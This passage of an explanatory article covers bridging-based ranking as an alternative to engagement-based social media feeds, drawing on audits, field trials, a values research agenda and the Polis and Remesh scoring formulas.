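# Bridging-based ranking and field trials of prosocial feed algorithms

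## What does a social media feed reward, and what is wrong with engagement?

Bridging-based ranking orders a social media feed so that posts rise when people on both sides of a divide value them. Most large platforms order their feeds mainly by engagement, meaning behaviour they can count, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. Critics argue that this favours posts that set people against each other, and they propose bridging-based ranking as a replacement for engagement or, more realistically, an addition to it. Aviv Ovadya named the idea in 2022. In 2024 and 2025 the Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested five alternative feeds, all meant to improve relations between people, on 9,386 participants.

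Much of this work has some connection to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Jonathan Stray of CHAI led the trial. He had earlier led a research agenda, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), with authors from Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. The idea of bridging-based ranking came from outside CHAI. Ovadya wrote his report as a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, and his collaborator Luke Thorburn was at King's College London.

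### How a feed gets its order

A feed is the output of a recommender system, software that chooses and orders items for a person, usually without a search query. Companies keep the details private, but Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together the usual design in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, drawing on company blog posts, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents. They found much the same stages across platforms.

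Automated filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. A fast, simple process then cuts the rest to about 500 candidates. The starting pool can run to billions of items, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), so nothing more elaborate is possible at this point. On a platform built around following, the candidates may be mostly recent posts from accounts the person follows. The system then scores each candidate and sorts by score. A last pass adjusts the order, for instance to break up a run of posts on the same topic.

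The scoring is the part that matters here. Models trained on past behaviour estimate, for this person and this post, the probability of a like, of a comment, of a share and so on. A formula called the value model combines those estimates into one number, and in its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × Pr(like) + w₂ × Pr(comment) + w₃ × Pr(share) + …

The company chooses the weights. Some are negative, such as the weight on the chance that a person will click "See Fewer Posts Like This". In practice, value models also contain terms unrelated to engagement, such as a penalty for probable low-quality news, so no large platform ranks by engagement alone. "Engagement-based ranking" is shorthand for systems in which the engagement terms mostly determine the ranking.

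On 13 August 2026, X, formerly Twitter, released the weights its feed algorithm uses, as Antipov (2026) reported for the Russian trade press in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through the code, lists a weight of 0.5 for a predicted like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for reporting the post. The weights multiply probabilities, not counts, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is so unlikely that it needs an enormous weight to affect the score at all. The company also keeps changing the weights. A later reading of the code by Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, lists 0.708 for a like.

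Suppose a platform ranks posts using only likes and replies, and gives a reply ten times the weight of a like, the ratio X used in August. It has three posts to order for one reader.

| Post | Pr(like) | Pr(reply) | Score (like × 1, reply × 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of a neighbour's garden | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 |
| A reporter's explanation of the city budget | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32 |
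| A tirade calling the other party's voters traitors | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 + 0.80 = 0.90 |

The tirade ranks first by a wide margin, even though this reader is least likely to like it. The reader may well be one of the "traitors", and the predicted reply a furious one, but a reply counts the same whatever its tone. With equal weights on likes and replies, the garden post would come first (0.31), ahead of the tirade (0.18) and the budget post (0.14). A company can produce the angry ordering without wanting anger in the feed, just by deciding that replies are valuable, which is a natural decision for a social network.

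### Who gains from it

Ovadya's *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022) considered how ranking affects readers, but was more concerned with how it affects the people who write posts. Attention brings money, status and power, so people have a reason to produce whatever a ranking system puts at the top. Humans have good evolutionary reasons to pay attention to claims that an enemy threatens their family. The ranking system detects that attention and promotes more posts of the same kind, and politicians, journalists and entertainers learn what works. Ovadya wrote that engagement-based ranking "rewards conflict creators over bridge builders". He conceded that this account was simplified and that academics disagreed about how much division recommender systems cause.

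The penalty for drawing no reaction can be steep. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, estimated that Twitter's algorithm reduced the visibility of tweets with no likes by 88%. (Some of that surely runs the other way, since a tweet that nobody sees gets no likes.)

Replacing scoring with a feed that shows posts from followed accounts newest first still leaves a ranking system, Ovadya argues, and one that rewards whoever posts the most. An account that posts forty times a day will appear near the top of its followers' feeds far more often than one that posts once a week, whatever either of them writes. People who want an audience therefore flood the platform, as Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms* describes. A scored feed can counter this. On X, according to JOPR, an author's second post in a feed keeps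 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, and so on down to a floor of 25%.

Chronological order also gives no guidance to a new user who follows nobody, or to a service like YouTube when it has to suggest the next video. Ovadya added that WhatsApp and text messaging, which run in time order, seem to share many of the problems of engagement-based social media in Kenya, India and Brazil. That comparison is loose, because a chat group differs from a feed in many ways, but the point about incentives is much harder to dispute. Chronological order is useful in research as a baseline that depends on whom a person has chosen to follow and involves no scoring.

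### Measuring division

To test any of this, researchers need a measure of division. A common one is affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. It measures dislike, which can be intense even between people who disagree very little about policy. Surveys often measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate their warmth toward a group from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55 points. If they later answer 75 and 23, the gap has narrowed by 3 points.

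Whether a 3-point change is large depends on how much people already differ. Researchers therefore often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of a measure among people, which also lets them compare thermometer points with minutes or clicks. If thermometer gaps have an SD of 30 points, a 3-point change is an effect of 0.1 SD. On a bell-shaped distribution, an effect of 0.1 SD would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile, and 0.5 SD would move them to about the 69th. Most effects of feeds are closer to 0.1 SD than to 0.5 SD.

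### Does hostility hold attention?

Critics of engagement assume that hostile posts draw more of it, and correlational evidence suggests that they do. *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an analysis of nearly 3 million posts by news outlets and members of the US Congress, in which users shared posts about the opposing political group twice as often as posts about their own. But a correlation like this could arise because people who enjoy conflict follow accounts that post hostile content.

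For an experiment reported in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 users, mostly through Twitter advertisements, who installed an extension in their desktop browser. For two weeks the extension only recorded what they saw and did. Then, without notice, it hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group for six weeks, while the control group saw everything. Text counted as toxic if an automated classifier scored it above 0.3. A score of 0.3 means that roughly three in ten human raters would call a comment rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The extension hid 7% of posts, comments and replies, and the average toxicity of what the treated users saw fell by 73%.

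Those users engaged less. An index that pooled time, content viewed, reactions, posts, clicks and advertising views fell by a small amount, 0.054 SD, though some of its components changed more. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and advertising views fell by 27% on Facebook and 6% on Twitter. The users spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, a shift that platform companies would want to avoid. The average toxicity of what the users wrote also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Hostility therefore seems to spread by example, in addition to any effect of the incentives Ovadya describes.

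The researchers ran a second experiment with 4,120 survey respondents and no feed tuned for engagement. This helps answer the objection that removing anything from a tuned feed will reduce engagement. Respondents who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%. The researchers also measured how much money people would need to read similar posts again. People seemed to want more for reading a hateful post than a neutral one, though the evidence is only suggestive. Profanity alone made no difference to the amount, and respondents found the profane post more entertaining.

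That last comparison bears on the standard defence of engagement, which is that clicks reveal what people want. A person can detest a post and still feel drawn to its comment section. The survey suggests that this happens with some toxic posts, but not all. The browser experiment was also limited because the extension did not work on phones. Participants reported doing 61% of their Twitter use and 56% of their Facebook use on a desktop.

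### Did Twitter's algorithm amplify it, and did users mind?

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) went further than showing that hostility draws clicks. Its audit of Twitter showed that a working algorithm promotes hostility that its users don't want. Smitha Milli was at Cornell Tech when the paper was published, and most of the co-authors were at Berkeley. CHAI funded the work, which first appeared as a preprint in 2023.

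In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online crowd-working site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets, about twenty each, in random order. They judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like that one, a question most audits leave out. For political tweets, they also judged the partisan slant, any hostility toward a political out-group, and whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side.

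Compared with the newest-first tweets, the algorithm's picks were more partisan and more hostile toward a political out-group (by 0.24 SD each), and angrier (by 0.47 SD). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. The algorithm's picks also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08 SD. To check that readers' own politics had not biased their ratings of the tweets, the researchers asked GPT-4, a language model, the same questions about the tweets and got broadly similar results.

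Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall to those in the newest-first timeline (by 0.06 SD), but they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18 SD). Twitter's internal experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. The algorithm was therefore doing well as measured by time spent, but choosing the wrong political tweets as measured by what users said they wanted to see.

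The audit measured people's reactions to single tweets moments after reading them, so it does not establish that anyone's affective polarization rose and stayed higher. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The newest-first tweets used as a baseline already reflected some of the algorithm's influence, because over time it affects whom people follow and what authors write. The audit could therefore underestimate the algorithm's effects.

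Later data from X are consistent with this. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users in autumn 2024. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their self-declared values (an average correlation of 0.30), while the values the algorithm amplified ran somewhat against them (−0.15). The researchers suspect that the mismatch comes from replies, which Twitter's 2023 code weighted up to 27 times as heavily as likes. People liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their replies fitted much less well, and Democrats' replies ran slightly against their values. This resembles the tirade example in the table, but the explanation is still a conjecture because only 149 participants supplied the engagement data behind it.

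If engagement is a poor guide to what people want, a platform could ask them. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-sorting each person's twenty or so tweets by whether that person said they wanted to see them (yes, indifferent or no) and keeping the top ten. These tweets were happier and less angry, partisan and hostile than the ones the algorithm selected.

The feed people asked for was more pleasant partly because the other side was missing, which is a serious drawback. Partisanship fell almost entirely because tweets from the other side disappeared. Hostility fell because people had screened out attacks on their own side, while attacks on their opponents stayed about as common as before. Readers also did not feel significantly better about their opponents than they did with the algorithm's picks.

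The pool was only twenty tweets, about half of them chosen for engagement, and people might welcome civil posts from opponents if there were any to choose from. The researchers also tested a slightly different rule. When a reader's answers left several tweets tied, it favored those less hostile toward an out-group instead of picking at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving readers more tweets from their own side. It was only a simulation, but the improvement came from judging how a post treats people on the other side, which was not among readers' stated preferences.

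## What did the research agenda led from CHAI propose?

Stray's research agenda, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, laid out what a platform could rank by other than engagement or readers' stated wishes. Stray and colleagues posted it in July 2022 with 21 authors, and a journal version with 22 appeared in *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems* in June 2024. It surveys what people might want from a recommender, how companies turn those wants into products, and what nobody yet knew how to do, but it contains no experiment. Its advice is mostly for engineers inside large platforms.

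### Why values, and whose?

The agenda defines values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", a definition taken from earlier work on technology design. People had asked the researchers why they didn't write about harms instead, since a feed that contributes to depression seems a more urgent problem than one that fails to make people happier. They granted that the difference is sometimes only a matter of wording. But medical ethics has long required doing good as well as avoiding harm, and in practice a recommender needs a positive goal because it has to put something at the top. A rule against false news removes some articles but doesn't determine how to rank the thousands of true ones that remain. Likewise, anyone who wants platforms to stop maximizing engagement needs to say what they should maximize instead.

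The researchers merged four earlier compilations into a list of values: a survey of AI ethics policies, a large BBC user research project, and two documents from the engineering body IEEE, one on measuring well-being and one on ethical design. They then consulted the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose roughly 100 member organizations include companies, universities, charities and media groups. About 40 people from those organizations rated the values in a survey and discussed them at a workshop. Of the 29 who gave their affiliation, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. Almost all were in the United States, so the researchers also drew on the feminist ethic of care, African philosophical traditions that stress bonds among people, and a set of "techno-moral virtues" meant to be global.

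They ended up with about thirty values, ranging from privacy and entertainment to awe and environmental sustainability. These were grouped under usefulness, well-being, legal and human rights, public discourse, safety, and societal values. Bridging corresponds most closely to one value, "tolerance, constructive discourse". An appendix gives each value an interpretation, a sample measure and a sample design. For control, the measure is whether people agree that they feel in control of their news feed. Some measures are only loosely related to their values. The one for safety is a sense that most people can be trusted, which surely depends on much besides a feed.

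### From a value to a working feed

Stray and colleagues illustrate the engineering with a news recommender whose owners have decided that readers should understand several political perspectives. The company assumes that readers currently see too narrow a range of articles and that a wider range would make them more tolerant. Stray and colleagues warn that the evidence for both assumptions is mixed. The work therefore begins with research into how the plan could backfire, since some people hold their own views more firmly after seeing opposing ones.

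Next, the team needs to decide what kind of diversity to measure. The authors choose "productive" diversity, in which people disagree in ways that turn out to be constructive. Human raters judge whether each set of articles includes constructive contributions from multiple perspectives. Their judgments become training data for a model that makes the same judgment automatically.

The team could now change the interface, for instance by placing related articles from other viewpoints below each story, or change the ranking. Ranking for diversity is hard because the system has to judge whole lists, not just individual articles. A fifth article defending the same tax cut, however good, adds little to a page that already has four. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁰ ways to pick ten articles from 500 candidates, so the system needs shortcuts.

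Companies first test a change on old data, then run an A/B test, in which a small random group of users gets the new version. If diversity rises but engagement falls, people inside the company negotiate over whether to accept the trade-off. Even if they adopt the change, another team tuning the feed for clicks could undo it without noticing. To prevent this, companies can set a "guardrail", a limit on how far any later change may lower the diversity score.

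These measures cover only the list of articles, so a feed could score very well on diversity without its readers becoming any more tolerant. The last step is therefore to keep checking outcomes, using surveys of affective polarization and fieldwork on how people experience being nudged toward tolerance.

### Ways to measure and ways to change

Behaviour is the easiest evidence of value to collect and by far the most abundant. It can also mislead in ways unrelated to anger or temptation. If older people read more slowly, a system that treats reading time as satisfaction will overestimate how happy they are with their feeds. Platforms can ask users directly through surveys, but only a few at a time. Platforms also pay people to label posts, and Sweden's public broadcaster has its editors rate each story for importance, public service value and lifespan.

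The authors were most interested in a method that combines behaviour and surveys. A platform asks a small sample of users whether a post was worth their time. It trains a model on the answers, using what it knows about the posts and about how those users behaved. The model then estimates what everyone else would have answered, and the estimate becomes one more term in the value model:

score = engagement terms + w × Pr(user would say "worth my time")

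In 2022, optimizing feeds for predicted survey answers was already common in industry, but there was almost no public research on it. The danger is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to get worse once people or machines optimize for it, as when teachers teach to the test. The platform therefore has to keep surveying users to check whether the predictions still match their answers.

Most of the available methods for changing a recommender add new signals to the score or give users new controls. More ambitious designs look further ahead than most recommenders, which are "myopic", meaning that they predict a person's immediate response to the next batch of items. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the results of a whole sequence of choices, could in principle serve goals that take months to reach, but companies have mostly used it for long-run engagement. Stray and colleagues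 describe one exception, a method from Singh and colleagues that adds a penalty based on the share of "unhealthy" content among the most exposed users, so that a good average can't make up for a few people's terrible feeds.

In one experiment, users were more satisfied when they had feed controls, even though the controls had random effects. In another, users could actually change how varied their feeds were, but how varied they thought their feeds were bore no relation to how varied they really were. A feeling of control and real control therefore have to be designed for separately, and according to the agenda, users need both.

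### What the list cannot settle

The authors consider a hypothetical case in which a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and research shows that diet videos make people with such disorders worse. The user keeps asking for diet videos. Showing them would respect the user's control over their feed but could harm their mental health. The authors ask whether overriding the request would be permissible, or even obligatory, and leave the question open. They also leave open whether a platform should infer illnesses at all, since an early warning could be very useful to someone, but privacy is a reason never to make the inference.

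One objection is that a list including nearly everything good can justify nearly any feed and doesn't help when two entries conflict. A call for "balance" doesn't specify how much weight an engineer should give each one.

Social choice theory, the part of economics that studies how to combine many people's preferences, can at least make the problem precise. Let uᵢ(f) stand for how good feed f is for person i, counting everything that person cares about. One could then pick the feed with the highest total:

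W(f) = u₁(f) + u₂(f) + … + uₙ(f)

Adding up a feed's value to each user is only one way to combine those values. If feed A is worth 10 to each of nine users and 0 to a tenth, and feed B is worth 8 to each of the ten, A has the higher total, 90 to 80, but B is better under a rule that protects the worst-off user. Arithmetic alone can't determine which rule to use. The values are also hard to measure, because people may be misinformed or addicted, or may exaggerate to get their way.

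Stray and colleagues largely concede the objection. They write that "there is no entirely bottom-up or value-neutral method of ethics", that designers can't avoid moral choices, and that they have deliberately not ranked their values. They claim to offer a shared vocabulary and a set of measures, which any process for settling trade-offs would need. They add that some conflicts are milder than they look, since a system can sometimes serve one group better without serving another worse. This is a reasonable defence of the list, but it leaves the hardest part, settling the trade-offs, to a process that did not exist, and it leaves open who is entitled to run that process.

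### Depolarization as a goal

Stray had already worked through one value in more detail in *Designing recommender systems to depolarize* (2022, first posted in 2021). The paper took its goal from conflict transformation, a peacebuilding tradition that treats conflict as normal and tries to make it less destructive. In an interview with Hendrix (2021) for *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?*, Stray gave the example of democracy, in which people vote instead of hitting each other with sticks.

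Stray did not think social media was the main cause of polarization. In an American experiment, people who left Facebook for a month became slightly less divided on the issues. But in Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who stayed off it around a week of genocide remembrance became more polarized, apparently because Facebook had given them more variety than their uniform offline circles did. Stray argued that platforms might still be a good place to intervene, whatever the cause of polarization.

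The agenda proposed intervening in three places. Moderation determines what is on the platform, ranking determines who sees what, and the interface determines how posts look and what people can do with them. Interface changes can be very simple. When researchers replaced a "like" button with a "respect" button, more people clicked it on arguments they disagreed with but thought were solid. On a Reddit science forum, a three-line notice about the rules nearly halved the number of comments moderators had to delete.

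For ranking, the popular idea was to show people more content from the other political side. Stray told Hendrix about an experiment in which people subscribed to opposing news sources for a month, and affective polarization fell by one point. It had been rising by about half a point a year for decades, so the drop reversed roughly two years' growth, a real but modest effect. Exposure can also increase polarization if people see the other side at its most hostile. Stray therefore suggested selecting for civility as well as diversity, using the kind of classifier that platforms already had for bullying and hate speech.

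Stray also doubted that this would work. As far as outsiders knew, nobody had tried any of it at scale, and a method that suits the United States may not suit Azerbaijan. The more lasting proposal was to measure polarization continuously, for example with feeling thermometers, and use the results to adjust the product. At first a company would use the thermometer to judge new features, as it already uses time spent. Later it might build models that predict how a post will affect a reader's feelings about the other side, and include those predictions in the ranking score.

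The argument for including polarization in the formula is that a system built for engagement can learn to stoke division without anyone intending it, so leaving polarization out isn't neutral. *Designing recommender systems to depolarize* also warns that any metric can do harm as a target. (A system built only to raise thermometer readings might stop showing politics.) Thermometer readings are also hard to use in ranking, because each one describes a person and reflects everything in that person's life, while a ranking system needs a number for each post. Milli and colleagues' audit asked whether a tweet made the reader feel better or worse about each side. That question would supply such a number, though the reaction it records may be gone in an hour.

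### What the platforms had learned

To find out how much of this companies had already tried, Stray and others held a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) reported the conclusions in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, along with the public evidence they could find, much of it from leaked Facebook documents. Some findings rest only on what participants reported about their own companies.

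Engagement ranking gets people to use a platform more, as companies intend. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day. But companies care most about retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. Participants generally believed that retention improves when the ranking score also rewards quality, as measured by ratings that don't depend on the viewer, such as clickbait or spam scores.

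The effect can take a long time to appear. When YouTube demoted videos it had classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. A month later they were more active than everyone else, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but two years later they were less active. Companies typically test a change for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. After a test that short, YouTube could easily have rejected its change and Facebook could easily have approved the worse of its two feeds, and both decisions would have been mistakes even by the companies' own commercial standards.

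Five of the seven platforms were already using surveys about individual posts to train ranking models. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Wording mattered a great deal. Users gave significantly different answers when asked whether a post angered them than when asked whether it would anger other people. Because so many people chose 4 or 5 on five-point scales, YouTube offered a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Still, when Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for that.

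Changes to ranking had much smaller effects on surveys about people's lives, typically moving well-being, polarization and similar broad outcomes by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. With the standard formula for comparing two groups, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, and 25 times as many for an effect of 0.01 SD. Surveying people beforehand can reduce these numbers. Effects this small make it hard to use such surveys to adjust a feed week by week. Narrower outcomes were easier to shift. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced negative social comparison by 2% but had no measurable effect on general well-being.

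The participants also agreed that posts which draw engagement from a varied audience tend to be of higher quality, the observation behind bridging scores.

### The open problems since 2022

The agenda closed with eight open problems, and progress on them has been uneven. Work on feedback that doesn't come from behaviour has probably advanced the most, at least in public. The workshop documented what companies were doing, and Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on stated preferences. In March 2024 Pinterest published a guide to this kind of feedback for other companies, according to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*. Its use is still "far from pervasive", according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute.

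The agenda also called for better measurement, where progress has come mainly from asking users about specific experiences. Meta asked users whether they had encountered bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days, and researchers at the University of Southern California's Neely Center have replicated many of its results from outside the company. Such measures can respond to a change in ranking, but well-being remains difficult to measure.

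The agenda also called for a way to involve everyone affected in choosing values. KInIT, a Slovak research institute, has tried one with an industry partner. KInIT's *D2.1 Validated self assessment and checklist for Trustworthy RS* (2026) describes how its researchers started from 31 of the agenda's values, had different groups rank them, and used the rankings to plan workshops. KInIT's *Project HERMES* reports that business people stressed efficiency and the organization's goals, outsiders stressed users' well-being and effects on society, and developers preferred values they could turn into code, such as accuracy. The exercise is useful for revealing these disagreements, but the conflicting rankings still have to be reconciled in a single feed.

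At the time of the workshop, platforms still lacked controls that people wanted to use. On most platforms, no more than a few percent of users touched any control other than following accounts. Meta found that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. The default therefore matters far more than whether a control exists. Some participants hoped that people would soon tell an AI assistant what they wanted to see. Others pointed out that users who don't use simple controls may not describe their preferences in writing either.

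Companies have learned a good deal about long-term retention but have published very little about other long-term outcomes. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that either nobody had run experiments on using surveys of well-being or polarization to steer feeds, or nobody had released them.

Two more of the problems are determining what effects recommenders have and getting companies and academics to work together. They are closely connected because the cleanest experiments need a platform's cooperation. Meta and outside academics ran large experiments together during the 2020 US election. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge did not need the platforms' cooperation because it re-ranked feeds inside participants' browsers, over six months.

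The last issue is the gap between lawmakers and engineers. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the "main parameters" of their recommenders, but Stray and colleagues objected that nobody could be sure what counted as one. A modern system has hundreds of interacting parts, and most of the settings would mean nothing to a user or a regulator. The misreadings of X's published weights partly support their objection.

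## How can a post be scored for its appeal across a divide?

Bridging-based ranking needs a score for each post, which a feeling thermometer can't supply. Ovadya defined it in 2022 as "a ranking algorithm that rewards behavior that bridges divides", and gave the example of two articles about immigration that a feed might show the same person, one likely to divide opponents further and the other likely to help them understand each other. An engagement-based feed would probably pick the divisive article, and a bridging-based feed would pick the other.

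Ovadya also imagined a country with a green party and a blue party. Two greens, Alice and Bob, and two blues, Oscar and Wendy, have reacted to four posts, which the system must rank for Igor, another green. An engagement-based system predicts that Igor will react much as Alice and Bob did, and ranks the posts accordingly. A bridging-based system puts the only post that people in both parties liked first, even though no green wrote it, and the most divisive post last.

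In 2023 Ovadya and Luke Thorburn defined bridging more fully as increasing mutual understanding and trust across a divide, which makes room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. The definition applies to a citizens' assembly with a human facilitator as much as to a feed. A system bridges only to the extent that it causes understanding and trust to rise. A count of likes doesn't measure that effect, so every practical score is a proxy for it.

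Ovadya wants bridging to find posts that people on both sides already receive well, rather than fill their feeds with posts from the other side, which can backfire. Ovadya and Thorburn also reject the common view that bridging means moving everyone to the political centre. Two people can come to understand each other's position on abortion without either changing their mind.

### Who stands where

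A system needs a model of a divide to score a post's appeal across it. Ovadya and Thorburn call this a relation model. It represents people, the items they react to, and how favourably each person regards each item. Some relation models are networks that link people who follow or reply to each other. Others are maps that place people with similar opinions close together.

In Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations, participants write short comments on a policy question and vote on each other's comments. The software records an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, which gives each person a row of numbers. It then reduces these rows to two dimensions, producing a map where people with similar votes are near each other, and divides the map into two to five clusters. Organizers don't have to specify what the divide is about, whereas Remesh, a commercial tool that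 the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, typically starts from groups that the organizers specify, such as Israelis and Palestinians.

A large social media platform already has something like the Polis map. Its recommender typically represents each user by hundreds or thousands of numbers learned from past behaviour, and people who behave alike get similar numbers. Those numbers may capture political divides, or they may mostly reflect other interests, such as football. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group*, part of the documentation from the nonprofit behind Polis, states that there is no one right way to detect the groups in a conversation.

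### What to look for in a post

Once the system has a relation model, it needs a signal, which is a number indicating whether a post is likely to bridge the divide. The signal can come from people's reactions, surveys, or the post's text.

Reactions are the cheapest source of data for a score, and Ovadya considered them the most portable. A score based on which users reacted to which posts works in any language, and on video as well as text. This matters because software handles the languages badly in many of the places where divisive feeds do the most harm. Researchers have proposed three patterns of reaction to look for.

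The best known is diverse approval, in which people who usually disagree with each other approve of the same item. The idea is that a reader takes a claim more seriously when it comes with support from an unexpected quarter. YourView, a nonprofit site that ran before Australia's 2013 federal election, applied this to people as well as comments. It rated participants as credible mainly if their comments won support from people who disagreed with them on the issue, and gave more weight to support from people who were themselves credible. (Google's original PageRank used the same circular logic for web pages, counting links from important pages more heavily.)

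Another pattern to look for is ratings that form one hump instead of two. If fifty people give a post one star and fifty give it five, the average is three stars, the same as if all hundred had given it three. But a chart of the ratings would show two humps, because the post split its audience. This method doesn't require knowing who belongs to which side. However, a post that everybody hates also has a single hump, and so does a post that only one side has seen. The method also needs ratings on a scale, and most feeds collect likes.

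The remaining pattern, exposure to diverse sources, treats showing people posts from outside their usual circle as bridging. It is the weakest of the three because it assumes that algorithms have confined people to bubbles, which a number of studies have failed to confirm, and that contact with the other side improves relations, which isn't always true. A platform that ranked for exposure could therefore increase it and still leave users angrier.

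Surveys come closer to the real goal. A platform can ask how a post made people feel about the other side, as Milli and colleagues did, or give them a feeling thermometer and link the answers to what they have just read. It can then predict everyone else's answers, as platforms already do with "worth your time" surveys. The results still depend on which question the platform chooses. Ovadya and Thorburn point to an intervention that reduced partisan animosity but increased support for partisan violence, so it would look like a success in a survey about animosity and a failure in one about violence.

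A post can be scored from its text before anyone has reacted to it. A classifier can look for contempt, dehumanizing language or sweeping blame of "them", but this risks penalizing people for how they talk. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, note that civility classifiers disproportionately flag comments in African-American English and comments about encounters with racism. A language model can also guess how each side would react. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) scored posts this way for its Diverse Approval ranker, but did not systematically validate the scorer.

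### Multiply or take the lowest

Once a system has groups and votes, diverse approval is simple to calculate. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the Polis formula. For each group, estimate the chance that a random member agrees with the comment, then multiply the estimates together:

Polis score = a₁ × a₂ × … , where a = (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2) in each group

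The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from producing extreme estimates. If one person votes and agrees, the estimate is 2/3 rather than 1. If nobody in a group has voted, it is 1/2.

Remesh uses the lowest approval rate in any group:

Remesh score = the smallest of a₁, a₂, …

Suppose equal numbers of greens and blues have now voted on the three posts from the engagement ranking example, and there are enough votes to ignore the added 1 and 2.

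| Post | Approval among greens | Approval among blues | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of a neighbour's garden | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| A reporter's explanation of the city budget | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| A tirade calling blue voters traitors | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The tirade led when the system rewarded replies, but it now comes last by a wide margin on either formula. Its average approval across everyone is 42.5%, the same as the budget post's, so a plain count of likes would have left them tied. Both formulas give even a small group something close to a veto. With three groups, a comment that 75% of each group approves gets a product of 0.42, while one approved by everyone in two groups but only 10% of the third gets 0.10. The Computational Democracy Project presents this near-veto as a defence against the tyranny of the majority.

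Neither formula transfers directly from a consultation to a feed. Polis chooses which comments each participant sees, so it can collect votes from every group, but posts in a feed mostly reach the author's followers. If 95 of 100 greens approve a post and no blue has seen it, the Polis formula gives 0.94 × 0.5 = 0.47, which is higher than the score for the garden example. A platform would need to require a minimum number of votes from each side or predict the missing votes.

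Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) show in *The Structure of Bridging* that the two formulas rest on different ideas of what it means to bridge, although they look similar and often agree when the groups are the same size. Suppose 100 people vote, 70 in one group and 30 in the other, and a comment wins 60 approvals. How should those 60 approvals be split between the groups for the comment to count as most bridging?

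| Spread of the 60 approvals | Approval rates | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 of the 70, 18 of the 30 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 30 of the 70, 30 of the 30 | 3/7 and 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The minimum is highest when both groups approve at the same rate. The product is highest when both groups supply the same number of approvers, even though most of the larger group then rejects the comment. Blair and colleagues explain this by counting connections, or pairs of approvers from different groups. Sixty approvers split evenly make 30 × 30 = 900 connections, while a split of 42 and 18 makes only 756.

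Both approaches have merit. If the purpose is to find a proposal that both communities would accept, equal rates seem the better test, and it is odd to rank first a comment that 57% of the majority didn't approve. If the purpose is to show people that they have something in common with someone on the other side, the number of such pairs is at least relevant. A platform that picks a formula for convenience is also choosing between these purposes, probably without noticing.

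### The trouble with one set of groups

Blair and colleagues raise a more basic objection to Polis and Remesh. Both systems divide people into groups once and then score every comment against that division, so a comment can look unifying because it splits people along a different line.

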